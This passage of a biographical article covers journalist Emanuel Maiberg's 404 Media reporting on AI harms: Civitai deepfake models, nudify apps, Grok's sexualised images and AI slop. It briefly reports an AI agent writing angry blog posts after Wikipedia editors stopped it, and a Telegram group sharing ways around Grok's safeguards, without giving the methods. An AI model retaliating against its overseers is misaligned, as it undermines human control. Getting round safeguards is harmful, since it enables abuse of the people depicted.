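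The founders have expanded the company slowly. In December 2023 it consisted of four full-time journalists, and in September 2026 Cole still described Ferreira and Gault as contributors. The four founders remain the only owners. They have asked readers in a survey how the company could grow sustainably.

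## Reporting and public views on AI, 2023 to 2026

Maiberg's 404 Media author page lists his interests as "little known communities and processes that shape technology, troublemakers, and petty beefs", a description that would also fit his 2014 investigation of cheat sellers. At 404 Media, he has spent years reporting on groups that use generative AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, a practice that Cole had brought to wide attention at Motherboard.

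By spring 2026 his page listed 411 posts, including podcasts and columns he shares with colleagues. In its anniversary posts, 404 Media credits the results of its reporting to the whole staff, so bylines better show which investigations were his.

### Civitai, 2023 and 2024

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million investment in it. Civitai allowed models that reproduced a particular person's likeness and models that produced particular kinds of pornography, but it banned nonconsensual sexual images. Maiberg's main finding was that the ban did little good, because people downloaded the models and made the images elsewhere.

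Maiberg learned this by spending time in the online groups where people made and traded such images and recommended Civitai models to each other. Many of the models depicted film stars, and some depicted private people. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, from 2023, was an early account of the trade. In it, Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said the threat had spread from people with a large digital footprint to anyone with even a modest one.

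That November, Maiberg reported that Civitai had introduced "bounties", which let users request a model of a particular style or person and reward the best one with a virtual currency. *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described at least one bounty for a private person with no significant presence online. 404 Media's founders credited the story to Maiberg in *Venture Capitalists a16z Fund Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn*, a podcast episode they recorded that week, just after breaking the news of a16z's investment.

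His next major story, on 5 December 2023, was about OctoML, the cloud computing company that generated images for Civitai. OctoML executives had said internally that some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media also saw prompts in which Civitai users had tried to generate such material, according to its article *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML at first planned to keep working with Civitai under new safeguards. It ended the relationship within days, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

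The OctoML story is the clearest case of Maiberg's AI reporting changing what a company did. OctoML already knew about the images from its own records, but it left only after the public knew too.

Civitai told Maiberg that his coverage was unfair because pornography made up only a minority of the site. OctoML had examined 50,000 images and classed about 60% as explicit. Civitai's chief executive countered in an interview with VentureBeat that less than 20% of what users posted was "PG 13 and above". In July 2025, Maiberg admitted on the 404 Media podcast episode *The AI Exodus Begins* that he had only his own experience of the site to set against that figure.

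By then Maiberg had better evidence from *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), for which Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had collected data on more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai. The study used the site's own content ratings. Maiberg said on the podcast that 56% of the images were rated "not safe for work" or higher by October 2023. Reading from the researchers' graph, he put the share at about 90% by the end of 2024.

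The chief executive's objection to OctoML's figure was reasonable, since people generate many images that they never post. But Wagner and Cetinic counted images posted on the site and still got nearly three times his figure, even though his category, "PG 13 and above", should cover more images than theirs, "not safe for work". When Maiberg asked him about it, he stood by his figure but conceded that people had begun using the site differently around the start of 2024.

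### The ban on models of real people

On 22 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person. That August, 404 Media listed the ban among the results of its reporting. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) had attributed the ban to increased pressure from payment companies as well as 404 Media's reporting, and noted that Civitai partly blamed new laws.

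Payment companies had already forced Civitai to make changes that spring. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site had banned depictions of self-harm and several kinds of sexual content. Civitai also stopped people from earning money on images of real people and made those images harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its payment provider, which Civitai did not name. Around 20 May, Civitai said it would have to stop taking credit cards on 23 May. From then on, users could not start new memberships or buy the currency used to generate images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

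In the same week, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, and places legal duties on platforms. Civitai announced its ban on content depicting real people a day before it lost the ability to take card payments.

Civitai said in its *Policy Update* (2025) that the ban was a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment partners, and that it had to finish the removals that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act and the European Union's AI Act. It did not mention journalists, but companies have little reason to credit their critics.

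Payment pressure best explains why Civitai removed pictures of real people when it did. The site was about to lose its income from card payments, and possible replacement payment processors had set it a deadline. The new American law explains less, because it concerns sexual images and Civitai also removed family-friendly pictures, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones.

The reporting may have had an indirect effect. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* criticised the company in 2023 for serving sites that produced such images. Shortly before the card cut-off, Maiberg also reported that people were using Civitai to cheaply make nonconsensual pornographic videos of anyone. Someone at the payment provider could have read either story, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. As Cole explained on the podcast, payment companies had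 already treated pornography as a high-risk business for years.

The reporting therefore probably added to Civitai's bad reputation, but payment companies forced the ban. Maiberg came close to this view in July, when he wrote that Civitai had banned the models because of pressure from payment processors.

### What happened to the deleted models

The ban removed more than 50,000 models, according to the Zurich researchers' count. Maiberg had predicted in May that it would slow people down only for a while, because the models' creators could upload them elsewhere. Civitai users also organised to save copies before the models disappeared.

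In July he found over 5,000 of the deleted models, about a tenth of the total, on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI tools. He traced the copies using a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic that listed what Civitai had removed. Most of the copies had generic names that hid their purpose. The share that survived is probably higher, because he counted only the copies he could trace on one platform.

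Hugging Face did not answer Maiberg's repeated requests for comment. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* noted that the company's rules banned sexual content made without explicit consent but did not forbid models of real people. Maiberg acknowledged that such models have legitimate uses, since two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock. But the vast majority depicted female celebrities, and Civitai had just deleted the originals because payment companies did not want to be associated with what people made with them.

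The same pressure soon reached another rival, Tensor.Art, where some Civitai users had planned to go. It "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and depictions of real celebrities that month, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The restrictions made the models harder to host on large commercial sites. But a year later, *Popular image generation models are creating deepfake nudes* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online extremism and abuse, reported that people could still easily use Hugging Face to create explicit deepfakes.

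### Nudify apps, open models and Grok

Maiberg reported on how people found nudify apps through large technology companies. These apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. In late 2024 he wrote that, after a 404 Media investigation, members of Congress were asking Apple, Google, Microsoft and others why they could not control deepfakes. In early 2025 Senator Dick Durbin pressed Meta to explain why it kept sending traffic to nudify services against its own policy. Meta later sued one app after 404 Media reported that the app had bought thousands of ads on Facebook and Instagram.

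Outside evidence suggests that the reporting got some apps removed. WIRED wrote in January 2026 that Apple and Google had taken some down over the previous two years, after investigations by the BBC and 404 Media. WIRED had been co-publishing 404 Media's articles since late 2024, so it was not fully independent, but it also credited the BBC.

The removals were either temporary or incomplete. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 600 identical ads for nudify tools that people in the UK could have seen on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, after Durbin had complained to Meta. In March 2026, ISD's researchers could still easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Other groups, including the Tech Transparency Project, had also reported apps to the stores, so Maiberg deserves only part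 of the credit.

In early 2025 Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an advanced video model that anyone could download and run. Maiberg reported that it became popular with people making AI pornography within about 24 hours. That spring he also found that 100,000 people were using a Telegram bot to make nonconsensual sexual videos with an open model released only a month earlier. Telegram shut down the bot after the story, according to 404 Media, but the underlying model remained available, and a company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

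Maiberg was also early to report on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In spring 2025 he wrote that Grok was publicly undressing women in images on X, Musk's social network. The practice caused a much larger scandal around the new year. Indicator's *Briefing* reported that on 31 December the AI detection company Copyleaks observed roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, which Copyleaks called a conservative estimate.

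In January 2026 Maiberg described a Telegram group whose members shared ways around the safeguards in Grok and other AI products. He had followed the community for a couple of years, so he could place the Grok scandal within a longer history of abuse. He expected Grok's problem to get "a lot worse before it gets better".

WIRED's findings supported him, reporting that videos from Grok's app and website, which are not public by default, were far more explicit than the images on X. X had said on 3 January that it acts against illegal content and that anyone who used Grok to make it would face consequences. Neither X nor xAI answered WIRED's questions. American, British and European authorities began trying to restrict sexual deepfakes over the following months, but by then the scandal involved much more than any one reporter's work.

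### AI slop in libraries, on Amazon and on Wikipedia

One of the clearest results of Maiberg's reporting came from his work on AI slop. In early 2025 librarians told him that taxpayers were already paying for low-quality AI-generated ebooks in public libraries. Soon after his story, Hoopla, a service that lets library users borrow ebooks, emailed librarians to say it was removing AI-generated books, although doing so would depend on how well it could recognise them. Maiberg discussed the effects of the investigation in another 404 Media podcast episode, *The Rise of AI Book Ripoffs*.

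In May 2025 Maiberg reported that a Coca-Cola advert celebrating authors had wrongly credited J.G. Ballard with writing a book and the words quoted from it. Coca-Cola withdrew the advert, according to 404 Media. That autumn Maiberg wrote about an attempt to profit from the recent death of the writer Kaleb Horton with an AI-generated biography on Amazon. He quoted one person who found such books disgusting at any time, "never mind under these circumstances".

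Maiberg also reported on investors' funding of AI slop. In autumn 2025 he reported that a16z, which had backed Civitai, was funding a startup that sold thousands of "synthetic influencers" for manipulating social media. He said this clearly violated the rules of every major platform. In spring 2026 he reported that a hacker had broken into a backend system at Doublespeed and tried to post memes calling a16z the Antichrist. Doublespeed, an a16z-backed company, uses large numbers of phones to flood social media with AI-generated influencers.

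In spring 2026, Maiberg reported that Wikipedia had banned AI-generated content after complaints about it began to overwhelm the site's volunteer editors. He also covered an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, that wrote angry blog posts after editors stopped it from creating articles. Around the same time, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* described translations with swapped sources and unsupported sentences. Editors restricted some of the paid contributors responsible.

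An article Maiberg wrote the previous autumn helps explain why editors wanted the Wikipedia ban, though his reporting did not cause it. The article covered Wikipedia's warning that fewer people were visiting the site because of AI, which could leave it with fewer volunteers and donors. AI was also giving editors more text to check, so fewer volunteers might have to do more work.

### His views on AI

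Most of Maiberg's stated views concern harm that AI is already doing. On the podcast, he called the number of models that Civitai had deleted "shocking" and said tens of thousands of people had custom models of their likeness. The evidence does not quite establish that because, as he acknowledged, some people had several models. 50,000 models would represent at least 20,000 people only if there were no more than 2.5 models per person on average. The number of people could be well below his estimate and still be very large.

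He went further in January 2026, when he wrote that nonconsensual sexual images, including images of minors, were "the cost of doing business with AI image generators". *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, shared his disgust but disputed this description. It argued that a product's design matters immensely, and that xAI had given people an unusually open system to probe for weaknesses. If companies could do nothing to reduce abuse, they would have little reason to try harder. But Maiberg had also written that some companies prevent it better than others, so he was probably describing how the industry behaves, not excusing it.

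Maiberg judges platforms by how people use them, whatever their written rules. He called Civitai "a porn platform" despite its stated policies, and he compared Hugging Face's silence with its own ethics group's view that AI should respect consent. The best reply is that a general-purpose host cannot know what every user will do with a file, and that a ban on all models of real people would also stop satire. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but a weaker defence of Hugging Face in this case, because Maiberg knew of at least 5,000 specific models with a history of abuse and said he would have given the company the links if it had asked.

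He was uneasy about leaving such decisions to payment companies, which he called the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish online. Cole said on the podcast that banks and card companies often don't take the time to separate abuse from legal, consensual adult work, so they ban both. In early 2024, she and Maiberg had warned that a coming clampdown on deepfakes might go too far and affect everyone, in an article they discussed on 404 Media's *This Is It. The Deepfake Reckoning*. The difficulty is clear in the Civitai case, where payment companies achieved in a few weeks what years of criticism had not.

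Maiberg has been sceptical about the benefits of AI at work. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, from May 2026, he treated the huge productivity gains that technology companies attribute to their own AI products as claims by interested parties. The companies could cite developers' reliance on these tools for much of their work, but that doesn't show how much more developers get done or what happens to their skills. Anthropic, for example, says AI writes 90% of the code for most of its teams, which is a measure of use.

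He had reported on a related Microsoft study in early 2025, under a headline saying that AI makes human cognition "atrophied and unprepared". The more careful summary below it said that people who used AI more at work did less critical thinking. That pattern alone does not show that using AI reduces critical thinking, since people may also turn to AI for tasks they already think about less.

Maiberg criticized AI in film on aesthetic grounds. In May 2025 he called a short film by Industrial Light & Magic, meant to show how the studio wanted to use generative AI for Star Wars, "completely embarrassing". A defender could fairly answer that one early demonstration is weak evidence of what artists might do with later tools.

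Maiberg's view of warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe is less clear. In April 2025 he reported that Google DeepMind was hiring a scientist to study the world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the news story did not state his own position. All four founders shared the byline on 404 Media's Behind the Blog column of 11 September 2026, which discussed how to talk about "AI doom". They write separate passages under their own names, so the byline does not show what Maiberg thinks. No statement under his own name has come to light on how journalists should treat such warnings, and his attention to present harms does not show that he dismisses future ones.
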